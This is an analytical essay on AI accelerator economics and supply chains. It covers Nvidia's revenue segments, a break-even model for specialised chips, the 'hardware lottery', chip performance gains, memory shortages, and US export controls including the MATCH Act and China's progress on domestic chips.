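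Nvidia has changed its categories several times. Its accounts for the year to January 2012 put data-centre processors in the same segment as workstation graphics cards, so the table starts later. In May 2026 it moved to two categories, Data Center and Edge Computing. The second covers PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots, cars and telecoms base stations (Nvidia, *Q1 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). Nvidia last reported gaming revenue separately for the quarter to January 2026, when it was $3.7 billion (Law, *NVIDIA Parks PC And Console Gaming Under "Edge Computing"*, 2026). That was about 5% of the $68.1 billion total for the quarter (Nvidia, 2026). Our World in Data's *NVIDIA’s quarterly revenue by market segment* combines the four older non-data-centre categories to keep its series comparable.

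The company also divides its revenue into two accounting segments, which are easy to misread. Tom's Hardware reports $106 billion for Compute & Networking and $9.8 billion for Graphics in the October quarter. Since everything outside data centres came to only $8.2 billion, at least $1.6 billion of the Graphics revenue must have come from data centres. Readers can no longer work out how much gamers spend from either set of categories.

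### When a specialised chip pays

Thompson and Spanuth model why buyers leave general-purpose processors. A specialised chip is faster at one job, but fewer buyers share its fixed costs, so each chip is more expensive. For the price of one specialised chip, a buyer could purchase several general-purpose chips over time, each better than the last. The specialised chip is worth buying if it does more work over the whole period than they would.

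Let S be the speed-up from specialising, g the yearly improvement in general-purpose chips, and T the number of years that the series of general-purpose chips would last. The buyer breaks even when

S = ((1 + g)^T − 1) ÷ (T × ln(1 + g)).

The right-hand side is the average speed of the general-purpose chips over T years, relative to the first one. T depends on cost:

T = (m ÷ 2) × (1 + F ÷ (c × N)).

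Here m is how long a buyer keeps each general-purpose chip, F is the fixed cost of the specialised chip, c is the cost of making one more chip of either kind, and N is the number of specialised chips produced. The paper puts m at four years, F at $30 million for a chip made on an older process, and c at $50. It also assumes another $50 of fixed costs per general-purpose chip, for a total of $100.

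Suppose a company wants 167,000 specialised chips. Including about $180 in fixed costs, each chip costs $230, the price of 2.3 general-purpose chips. Used one after another for four years each, those general-purpose chips would last 9.2 years. Between 2000 and 2004, general-purpose chips improved by 48% a year in performance per dollar. At that rate, the newest chip after 9.2 years would be nearly 37 times as fast as the first, and the average over the whole period would be about 10 times as fast. A specialised chip would therefore have to be about 10 times as fast as the first general-purpose chip to be worth buying. Between 2008 and 2013, the improvement was only 8% a year, and at that rate the specialised chip would have to be only about 1.5 times as fast.

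The same equations give the number of chips needed for a given speed-up:

| Speed-up from specialising | Break-even volume at 48% a year | Break-even volume at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

Rewriting software raises these thresholds because it adds to the fixed cost. At the paper's estimate of $11 per line, rewriting a 100,000-line program would add about $1 million, and rewriting one the size of Microsoft Office would add about $500 million.

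The lower thresholds imply that buyers plan further ahead than any buyer does. At 27,000 chips, the fixed cost per chip is $1,111, so one specialised chip costs as much as 11.6 general-purpose chips, which would last 46 years if used one after another for four years each. A data centre would instead run them all at once. If the job divides up well, they would do more work from the first day than one specialised chip that is 10 times as fast. On this comparison, a tenfold speed-up is worth its cost from about 32,000 chips and a twofold one from 200,000, whatever the rate of improvement. The equations also leave out electricity, which usually favours the specialised chip. The model's general conclusion seems right, but its thresholds are only rough guides.

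Events since 2018 support the argument about volume. Google designed its first TPU after calculating in 2013 that three minutes of voice search per user per day would require it to double its data-centre capacity. At Epoch AI's prices, each Ironwood TPU now costs Google about $21,600 less than the same rated 8-bit computing power in Nvidia B200s. If a generation of TPUs cost $1 billion to design, the savings would cover that cost after about 46,000 chips. Broadcom shipped about 17 times that many in the third quarter of 2026. The calculation ignores software costs and the discount Google probably gets from Nvidia, but neither is likely to offset a difference that large.

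Nvidia's sales fit the model too. In the October 2026 quarter, its revenue from the largest cloud and internet companies rose 71% from a year earlier, while its other data-centre revenue rose 195%. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia no longer reports gaming GPU sales as a separate segment* argues that almost none of these other buyers could afford to develop a chip of their own. But some may be renting their GPUs to the same AI laboratories, so the difference in growth isn't a clean test of the model.

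The model explains less about why specialisation is happening now. Thompson and Spanuth stress the slowdown in general-purpose chips, but Google's TPU replaces GPUs, which are improving quickly. The size of the market and Nvidia's profit margin of about 75% probably matter more. Thompson and Spanuth also expected specialised chips to depend less on the newest manufacturing processes, and warned that chip makers would struggle to finance further miniaturisation. Instead, buyers of AI accelerators have become some of the main customers for advanced processes.

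Many general-purpose designs remain in use because of the fixed cost of developing specialised replacements. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) gives the example of Linux, which nobody has rewritten as specialised operating systems even though these can be much faster. In Thompson and Spanuth's equations, the fixed cost F appears only divided by the volume N, so halving F would halve every break-even volume. If AI tools make chip design much cheaper, many smaller markets could get their own specialised chips.

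### The hardware lottery

The chips that sell well may also affect which ideas researchers pursue. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is the neural network. By 1989 researchers had most of the necessary methods, but CPUs were badly suited to the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need, and the networks were not widely accepted for decades. Gaming GPUs happened to handle these multiplications well. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

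Hooker worries that today's accelerators could hold back other ideas in the same way. She cites work by Paul Barham and Michael Isard on capsule networks, which were designed to handle rotated objects and the arrangement of their parts better than standard image models. Capsule networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, because some of their steps aren't matrix multiplications.

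It is hard to test whether hardware decided the outcome because, as Hooker concedes, researchers can't easily model how an idea would have done on different chips. Slow training surely discouraged people from working on capsule networks, but the idea might have failed on fast hardware as well. Nvidia accounts for 91% of chip mentions in AI papers, which shows that few ideas are tried on other chips. Air Street Press also points out that papers using start-ups' chips often have authors from the chip company. Such limited testing makes a hardware lottery more likely, but it doesn't show that any good idea has lost.

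*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers aren't completely stuck with the hardware they have. They can write algorithms for chips that are still in development, and so help to create a market for them. They can also change an idea to suit current chips. In 2024 Tri Dao and Albert Gu redesigned Mamba, an alternative to the Transformer (the network design behind most chatbots), so that it relied more on matrix multiplication. They reported that its core layer ran two to eight times as fast. The idea survived the redesign, although a sympathetic reader of Hooker could take this as proof of her point, since the hardware determined its form.

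Chip makers have also adapted hardware to research. In 2020 Hooker wrote that chips poorly supported some methods, including those that store a network's numbers with fewer bits, and predicted that the next few generations would correct this. Nvidia's chips now have units for 4-bit numbers. Hooker explained that chip makers invest in methods with a clear commercial use, but this doesn't settle what happens to ideas without one.

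*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) adds that the lottery can speed up research by concentrating effort on methods that already work well. It suggests that text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several steps, might suffer because designers optimise chips for Transformers. That example looks weak, because many text-diffusion models are built from Transformer layers, and in 2025 the start-up Inception reported that its own model generated over 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second on Nvidia's H100. The risk is probably greatest for ideas that need a different kind of calculation.

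### What AI demand has done to the pace

Nvidia's research and development spending rose from $1.4 billion in the year to January 2015 to $12.9 billion in the year to January 2025. Revenue rose much faster, so research fell from 29% of revenue to 10%. Revenue was still growing faster than spending in the October 2026 quarter, when it slightly more than doubled from a year earlier while total operating expenses, which include sales and administration, rose 57% to $9.2 billion.

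Nvidia releases a better product every year, but still takes about two years to release a new architecture. The H100 first shipped in 2022, about two and a half years after the A100 first shipped in 2020. Blackwell followed a little over two years later, and Rubin just under two years after Blackwell. In the years between new architectures, Nvidia sells improved versions of the existing design, such as the H200 and the B300.

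It is less clear that the AI boom has helped buyers get more computing power for their money. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, mostly before the boom, and found that computing speed per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. The H100 later sold for about $30,000, while the same 8-bit computing power on the newer B200 costs $14,600, based on Epoch AI's prices. Computing power per dollar therefore doubled in a little over two years, only slightly faster than the old trend, and H100 prices varied so much that the difference may not be real.

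AI demand may still have made a large difference. By 2013, performance per dollar in ordinary processors was improving by only 8% a year, and GPU progress might have slowed in the same way without a new source of money, though there is no way to test this. AI demand has most clearly affected the size of each product and the number sold.

### Where the gains come from

Nvidia often compares a new chip's speed at one precision with an old chip's speed at another, which mixes several kinds of progress. Its specifications make it possible to separate these roughly. The speeds below are peak rates that exclude gains from shortcuts for matrices with many zeros.

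| | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | B300 (2025) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Transistors, billions | 80 | 208 | 208 | 336 |
| Shortest number format | 8-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit |
| Operations a second in that format, quadrillions | 2 | 10 | 15 | 50 |
| Memory speed, trillion bytes a second | 3.35 | 8 | 8 | 22 |
| 64-bit operations a second, trillions | 34 | 40 | about 1.3 | 33 |

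The B200's headline speed is about five times the H100's. Using two dies accounts for a factor of two, and going from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers accounts for another factor of two. The remaining improvement is only about 25% per die, most of which probably comes from extra transistors and higher power. Smaller transistors contributed little, because both chips use versions of the same manufacturing generation.

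The B300 is 50% faster than the B200 at 4-bit arithmetic, with the same number of transistors. Nvidia gave up nearly all of the chip's 64-bit capability and let it draw up to 1,400 watts, twice the H100's limit.

Smaller transistors mattered more in Rubin, which uses a 3 nm process and fits 1.6 times as many transistors as the B200 onto two dies. Its peak 4-bit speed rose further, to five times the B200's, partly because of a compression technique for running trained models. Nvidia puts its training speed at 35 quadrillion operations a second, 3.5 times the B200's.

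From the H100 to Rubin, peak speed in each chip's shortest number format rose by a factor of about 25. The second die contributed a factor of 2, denser transistors about 2.1, and shorter numbers 2. The remaining factor of 3 comes from changes in the circuits, higher clock speeds, more power and the compression. Smaller transistors also contributed to this factor because they use less energy per operation. Two of these gains will be hard to repeat, because 4-bit numbers can't be halved many more times and larger packages cost more to make and cool.

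### What the newest chips do well

A multiplier for short numbers needs much less area than one for long numbers, so low precision lets designers fit more arithmetic onto a chip. It also reduces the data that memory has to deliver. But four bits can represent only 16 values. In Nvidia's 4-bit format, the positive ones are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The chip therefore stores numbers in blocks of 16 with a shared scale. If the largest number in a block is 0.9, for example, the scale is 0.15, because 6 × 0.15 = 0.9. A value of 0.31 becomes 2 on this scale and comes back as 0.30. Small values in a block can lose a lot of accuracy. In this example, 0.05 becomes 0.5 and comes back as 0.075.

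Neural networks tolerate such errors surprisingly well. In 2025 Nvidia researchers trained a model with 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly in this 4-bit format. They reported test results close to those of an 8-bit version, but had to keep some layers at higher precision. Nvidia sells chips that support 4-bit arithmetic, and many AI models are far larger than the one it tested, so this result alone doesn't establish how well 4-bit training works in general.

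Memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. The H100 can do about 590 8-bit operations for each byte it fetches, and Rubin can do nearly 2,300 operations on 4-bit numbers. Part of this increase is harmless because a byte holds two 4-bit numbers. The count of operations per number fetched hardly changed between the H100 and the B200, then nearly doubled with Rubin.

This matters particularly for inference, the use of a trained model to answer requests. When a chatbot reads a long prompt, the chip can keep its arithmetic units busy by processing many words at once. When the chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, the chip has to read much of the model from memory for each token, unless it can serve many users together. These two jobs suit different chips. In September 2025 Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a processor for reading long prompts that uses cheaper memory than HBM. Groq,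 whose technology Nvidia licensed that December, keeps data in fast memory on the chip itself to produce answers quickly. Air Street Press finds that Groq's chips appear in papers mainly where a fast response is important, and expects start-ups to settle into such niches while Nvidia keeps the general market.

A chip that only runs trained models is a safer investment when developers agree on how models work, but the investment still relies on their methods not changing during the chip's life. Hooker cites an estimate that new hardware is economic only if it is used for more than three years.

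### Scientific computing

Scientists who simulate the weather, molecules or the flow of air often need 64-bit numbers, because rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Nvidia's AI chips have stopped getting faster at 64-bit arithmetic. The B300 has very little capability for it, and Rubin performs 33 trillion native 64-bit operations a second, slightly fewer than the H100 did four years earlier.

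Nvidia has responded by imitating 64-bit arithmetic in software. The program splits each long number into several short ones, multiplies those on the chip's low-precision units and adds the results. Nvidia rates Rubin at 200 trillion operations a second for matrix multiplication done this way, about three times the H100's best 64-bit rate. The method helps programs that are mostly big matrix multiplications, but many simulations spend most of their time on other steps, which still depend on the chip's native 64-bit circuits.

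Scientific users still benefit from some new chips. Memory speed limits many of their programs, and Rubin's memory is more than six times as fast as the H100's. AMD has also announced a version of its next accelerator, the MI430X, with strong native 64-bit support. But scientific computing now depends on features that AI customers happen to want or that a supplier chooses to keep. This fits fairly well with Thompson and Spanuth's prediction that users with too little buying power to get their own chips would end up in a "slow lane".

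### Memory and consumer products

Consumers compete with AI data centres for memory even when they don't want an AI chip. The three companies that make HBM also make most of the world's ordinary working memory. A bit of HBM takes up far more factory capacity than a bit of ordinary memory, about three times as much according to Micron, one of the three. At that ratio, a manufacturer that made only ordinary memory and moved 10% of its wafers to HBM would make 10% less ordinary memory, and its total output in bits would fall by nearly 7%.

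Manufacturers are moving production towards AI components, which squeezes supplies for consumer electronics and pushes prices up, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence, cited by ABC News. In December 2025 Micron said it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand. Nvidia's supply commitments grew from $279 billion to $390 billion in the October 2026 quarter, which the company attributed mainly to multi-year memory contracts. Consumer electronics makers will find it hard to outbid a customer that can commit so much money so far ahead.

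In the same quarter, Nvidia's sales outside data centres rose 42% year on year, to $8.2 billion. But that total includes workstations, robots and cars, and higher prices may account for some of the growth, so the increase doesn't show that gamers are getting more or better chips.

### A video game company's controls

Some lawmakers think Nvidia's internal controls didn't keep up with the change in its business. The company's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified privately to two House committees on 2 December 2026, during congressional inquiries into how Nvidia's chips reached China. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, told reporters afterwards that Nvidia had probably had "controls like a video game chip making company", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

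Nvidia's chief executive set out the company's position in a statement to the Senate the next day, although he wasn't replying directly to Mast. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that Nvidia already invested heavily in trade compliance and had a global team that checked potential sales for warning signs. He said the company had also created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that its board had set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. But he admitted that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently" Nvidia's place in geopolitics. He repeatedly mentioned the company's origins in video games during the hearing, and some lawmakers seemed to doubt his explanation, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

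Nvidia is unlikely to have overlooked the issue altogether. The United States restricted sales of its most powerful chips to China in October 2022, and data centres overtook games in its yearly revenue a few months later. Nvidia then designed products, including the H20, to fit the export limits, so its engineers and managers understood early on that governments cared about these chips. It seems more likely that its checks on customers lagged behind. Mast was giving his own impression of testimony that the public can't read, and he said "probably". The new posts suggest that Nvidia found something missing, though a company under investigation would have good reason to create them anyway.

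## Who can manufacture the chips, and what leverage that gives governments

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design competing chips but depend on largely the same manufacturers. A government with authority over those manufacturers can affect all four designers' chips at once, and can also stop the manufacturers from making chips for a Chinese designer. Its leverage depends on how quickly other companies could do the same work.

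### The firms behind five critical steps

TSMC dominates leading-edge fabrication. In its model of chip components, Epoch AI assumes that TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for processes of 5 nm and below, with a range of 85% to 95%. Epoch AI gives a range partly because analysts' usual figure of 90% may include the older 7 nm generation. Samsung and Intel have most of the rest of the capacity.

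These processes rely on lithography machines that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells EUV machines (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). The previous generation uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength and so prints coarser patterns. ASML leads in DUV machines too, but the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon also make them.

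Three firms make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix had more than half of sales in 2025 by most market researchers' counts. Micron's HBM revenue was nearly $2 billion in the quarter to August 2025, a little over a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate of the world total, and Samsung had most of the rest. In chip-design software, the research firm TrendForce put Synopsys at 31% of 2024 sales, Cadence at 30% and Siemens at 13%.

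| Step | Main firms and home countries | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (United States) | TSMC has about 90% of capacity at 5 nm and below |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Nearly all output |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan), with SPIL (Taiwan) and Amkor (United States) in a smaller role | Nearly all high-end accelerators use TSMC's process |
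| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | Sole supplier |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (United States), Siemens (Germany) | About three-quarters of sales |

Governments can also have power over foreign firms that operate in their countries. Siemens, for example, runs its chip-software business from the United States, and Samsung and SK Hynix have some of their biggest memory plants in China.

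### Shortages and bottlenecks

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, measured by value, and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, but only 10% of its leading-edge wafers. Nvidia alone used 69% of the memory, 59% of the packaging and 7% of the wafers. Apple probably buys more 3 nm wafers than all four designers combined. TSMC could therefore make many more AI dies from wafers that now go to phones, if there were enough memory and packaging for them.

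To get these figures, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips sold by the number of parts in each chip, adds an allowance for parts lost to manufacturing faults, and assigns the result to the quarter when the factories probably used the parts. It then divides this result by an estimate of total supply. Its yearly figures are more reliable than its quarterly ones, which depend heavily on the assumed timing.

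Even so, the quarterly figures suggest that the tightest input changed from CoWoS packaging to HBM during 2025. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity at the end of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then raised its capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month to 66,000 within a year, and the designers' share fell to 84% in the last quarter of 2025. Their share of HBM rose from roughly two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in that quarter.

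A bottleneck is a step that very few firms can perform and that no other firm could take over quickly. It ends only when another firm learns to do the work. This makes it different from a shortage like the one in packaging, which TSMC ended by expanding. Governments had as much leverage over packaging after that expansion as before.

Whether a supplier is a bottleneck depends on how hard it is to replace rather than on its market share. A government that controlled a firm with 90% of sales would gain little if buyers could replace that firm within a year, while even a small supplier can be a bottleneck if it makes a part that every factory needs. A bill before the US Congress applies a similar test to chipmaking equipment. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) defines "key chokepoint" equipment as equipment that no country of concern,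 such as China, produces in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The definition leaves out how soon China could produce it, although officials would have to review the list of such equipment every year.

### The leverage argument

In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that networks of finance, information and trade tend to run through a few hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can use it to monitor what passes through or to cut off an opponent. They called this "weaponized interdependence". One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. The United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist funding after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. The same two options exist in chip manufacturing, because a foundry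 knows who has ordered which chips and can refuse an order.

Applied to AI chips, the argument has four premises:

1. Very few firms can perform a production step.
2. A government that is willing to act has jurisdiction over all of them.
3. No substitute from outside its jurisdiction will arrive in time.
4. The government's rule will not itself bring the substitute into being.

If all four are true, the government can deny the step to a rival or attach a condition to it, such as requiring every chip to contain a security function.

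Few firms can perform any one of the five steps, but some steps are easier to get around than others. A Chinese factory can't copy an EUV machine that it has never had. Chip-design software is much easier to copy, and a designer that loses its supplier can often keep using the version it has. In May 2025 the US government told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens to stop supplying this software to China. It clearly had jurisdiction, even over a German-owned supplier, and all three complied. But it lifted the restriction little more than a month later, in early July, as part of a trade truce.

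### How American law reaches foreign factories

Most of the firms in the table are outside the United States. American export controls reach them mainly through the foreign direct product rule, which treats some goods made abroad as if they were American exports.

The rule has two tests, and the first is how the product was made. A foreign-made chip can fall under the rule if it is the direct product of American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant in which a major piece of equipment is such a product. Leading-edge factories use American machines to deposit, etch and inspect layers of a chip, so practically all their output meets this condition. The second test is where the product is going and who will use it. TSMC makes Apple's chips with the same machines, but the rule doesn't stop TSMC from selling them to Apple.

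If Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the Ascend line of AI chips, asked TSMC to manufacture one in Taiwan, TSMC would need an American licence even if the chip never entered the United States. It would need the licence because it would be using American equipment to make a chip for a restricted customer. The United States extended its export rules to cover such orders from Huawei in 2020, and TSMC stopped supplying the company that September.

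In 2022 the United States applied a version of the rule to advanced computing chips in general. In December 2024 it took the same approach to HBM, restricting sales by SK Hynix and Samsung as well as Micron.

American officials can't inspect a Taiwanese or Korean factory at will, but they can cut off a company's supply of American equipment, parts and software if it breaks the rule. The rule therefore depends on American chipmaking tools being hard to replace. If foreign factories could do without those tools, they would have less reason to obey, and some now have an incentive to look for alternatives.

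The United States can also claim jurisdiction over foreign goods that contain American parts. In October 2023 it restricted two of ASML's DUV models, the 1970i and 1980i, on this basis, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, a Croatian report based on Reuters. Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for Dutch sovereignty. In September 2024 the Dutch government brought the same models under its own licensing rules, and the trade minister, Reinette Klever, said she had made the decision for the country's security. China's commerce ministry said it was "dissatisfied" and accused the United States of coercing its allies, according to Evertiq's *China ‘dissatisfied’ with Dutch controls on ASML chipmaking tools*.

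### The MATCH Act and Dutch consent

In April 2026 two Republican and two Democratic U.S. senators introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). The bill would require American officials to ask allied countries that supply chipmaking tools, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, to match American restrictions. If the allies didn't agree by a deadline, the Commerce Department would have to impose American restrictions on their companies.

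The Senate version sets the deadline at 150 days and allows an extension of up to 90 days, as Zhang reported in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026). The House committee text from April sets it at 240 days and allows a single extension of up to 60. If the act became law at the end of December 2026, the deadline would fall between late May and late October 2027.

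The House text would cover an allied product if it met the direct product test or contained any amount of controlled American content. It would also cover any product containing a chip that was presumably made with American technology, which must include almost every modern machine. It would exempt existing factories in China that foreign companies own and operate, and officials could drop the American controls for a country that adopted equivalent ones. The act would expire after five years.

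As of 4 December 2026 the act was not law. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which still had to pass, and that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, had approved the act on 3 December. Negotiators had also softened the rules on servicing. The earlier version would have barred ASML and other toolmakers from maintaining restricted machines in China, but the new version would let them do so with American permission.

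Chinese factories are thought to be running more than 300 of ASML's DUV machines, and bought more than $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). IO+ reported in November that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC had stockpiled enough of them for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would have little effect on those companies at first. But without ASML's maintenance, the factories' yields would start to decline within 12 to 18 months. How strict the MATCH Act is in practice would depend largely on which servicing licences officials granted.

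Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* describes the MATCH Act's biggest change as the transfer of authority from the executive branch to Congress. The softened version would partly reverse that transfer, because officials would regain some discretion each time ASML applied to repair a machine.

The Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act. Its foreign ministry called the bill's reach into other countries "unacceptable", and the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing on 25 November that the Dutch focus was on "making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed". ASML has a lot at stake. According to Zhang, China accounted for 29.1% of its sales in 2025, and the company expects about 20% in 2026. Other published figures for 2025 range from 27% to 33%. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that a full ban on servicing could reduce revenue by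 14% to 15%.

A government that opposes a bill may still comply once it is law. In 2019 the Dutch government stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China under heavy American pressure, and in 2024 it adopted American restrictions that its parliament had questioned. The Netherlands and Japan have both imposed national controls on chipmaking tools since 2023. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* argues that the two countries can't impose controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 42-country agreement on exports with military uses, but given their national controls, any legal obstacle can't be absolute.

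CSIS argues more convincingly that China could retaliate. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands, partly in response to American pressure. China retaliated, and the resulting shortage of parts shut down Honda plants in Mexico. Under decrees issued since then, China can severely punish a foreign company that drops a contract because another country's sanctions require it, so ASML could break Chinese law by obeying American law.

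The United States could put pressure on ASML without Dutch help. The House text suggests restricting essential components, and lists deep ultraviolet light sources among the items to review. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes them in San Diego. But Intel, Micron and TSMC's Arizona plant all need ASML's machines, so severely restricting ASML's supply of parts would also damage the American chip industry. Blocking ASML's business with particular Chinese factories would be much easier.

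American policy also makes Dutch consent harder to win. The United States let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds while lawmakers were asking ASML to give up sales there. CSIS adds that BIS has lost many of the specialists who negotiated earlier agreements. The second premise of the leverage argument requires a government that has jurisdiction and is willing to use it, and in lithography neither the Netherlands nor the United States always meets both conditions. The United States can probably get much of what it wants from the Dutch government, but only by making growing concessions and accepting exceptions.

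### China's chips in 2026

Whether a substitute will arrive in time depends mostly on China. SMIC, its leading foundry, has no EUV machines and makes its most advanced chips with DUV. To print features too fine for a single DUV exposure, engineers split the pattern into parts and expose the same layer several times, which adds steps and faults. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market* reports a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the finished processor, compared with about three months on similar TSMC processes.

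In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* described SMIC as stuck at 7 nm. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, thought in 2024 that Chinese firms could use DUV machines to make 5 nm and perhaps 3 nm chips, but with worsening yields and at an uneconomic cost. A government may still pay that cost if it wants the chips badly enough.

SMIC can probably make enough dies for Huawei's Ascend chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and better at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In its baseline forecast, Ascend production needs at most 20,000 wafers a month.

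Memory is a much tighter limit. No Chinese firm can yet make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). CXMT, the largest Chinese producer of ordinary working memory, is reportedly making early trial runs of HBM3E, the type in Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Huawei designs its own HBM but doesn't say who manufactures it.

Prices also suggest a memory shortage. In September 2026 the Argentine newspaper Ámbito, relaying Reuters, reported that Chinese chip makers were buying HBM on the grey market at several times the price paid elsewhere. Ámbito's *Con Huawei al frente, los fabricantes chinos de chips aumentaron su precio* puts the new price of Huawei's best accelerator, the Ascend 950DT, at over 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000. That was 20% to 50% more than Huawei had quoted less than two months earlier, and about what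 a B200, a much faster chip, costs elsewhere.

Stockpiles have reduced the effect of the memory controls. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Samsung shipped around 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024, just before the controls took effect. An Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so that month's shipments would be enough for about 1.75 million chips. The MATCH Act's negotiating period could give Chinese factories another chance to stockpile. The House text would let officials extend the deadline only if they explained how they were preventing this.

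Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory. If it had only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

The Council on Foreign Relations also puts Huawei's total computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, using deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's production, but its forecast of 2% for 2027 looks too low. In that scenario, Huawei's output rises from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 4 million in 2027, while its computing power falls from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%. Even if Huawei's chips didn't improve, Nvidia's output of computing power would have to grow 12.5-fold in two years. At the market's recent growth rate of about 2.5 times a year, Nvidia's output would grow about sixfold, and Huawei's would still be about 4% of it.

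Chip counts make China look stronger than it is, because most of its high-end chips are considerably weaker than Nvidia's. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, more than twice as many as in 2025 and about 13% of the world market. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which went into mass production in March 2026, performs between Nvidia's H100 from 2022 and its H200 from 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

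Huawei makes up for some of this by connecting many chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 processors and performs about 300 quadrillion operations a second, but uses nearly four times the power of comparable Nvidia equipment. In September the company brought forward the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. The AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the earlier Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Some buyers can therefore already use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, particularly to run trained models, but Chinese developers still depend on Nvidia chips for training.

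Chinese lithography is further behind. CSIS reports that domestic machines meet only about 1% of the country's needs. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype machine that could generate EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. A machine that works in a laboratory may need years of further development before a factory can rely on it.

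On this evidence, the third premise holds for most of this decade if "in time" means before China can match the total computing power of Nvidia's customers. But it has already failed if the aim is to keep Chinese companies from having any advanced accelerators.

### Do controls create the substitute?

The most common objection to export controls is that they give Huawei a protected home market. Nvidia chips provided about 90% of China's AI computing power before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In May 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei, the news site Forkast reported. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. That revenue pays for new designs, and Chinese programmers have a reason to write software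 for Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's CUDA platform.

The objection is partly right. The controls removed Huawei's strongest competitor, and Chinese buyers who would have preferred Nvidia now help Huawei find faults and improve its products. Thompson and Spanuth's cycle, in which sales pay for better chips, can also work inside a protected market.

But the revenue doesn't prove that the controls caused all of this. China's government had been trying to reduce chip imports for years before 2022, and it now pushes companies to buy domestic chips even when American law allows imports. Nvidia also didn't lose the market completely. It made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the October 2026 quarter, Eastland reported, although it has stopped selling the H200 there.

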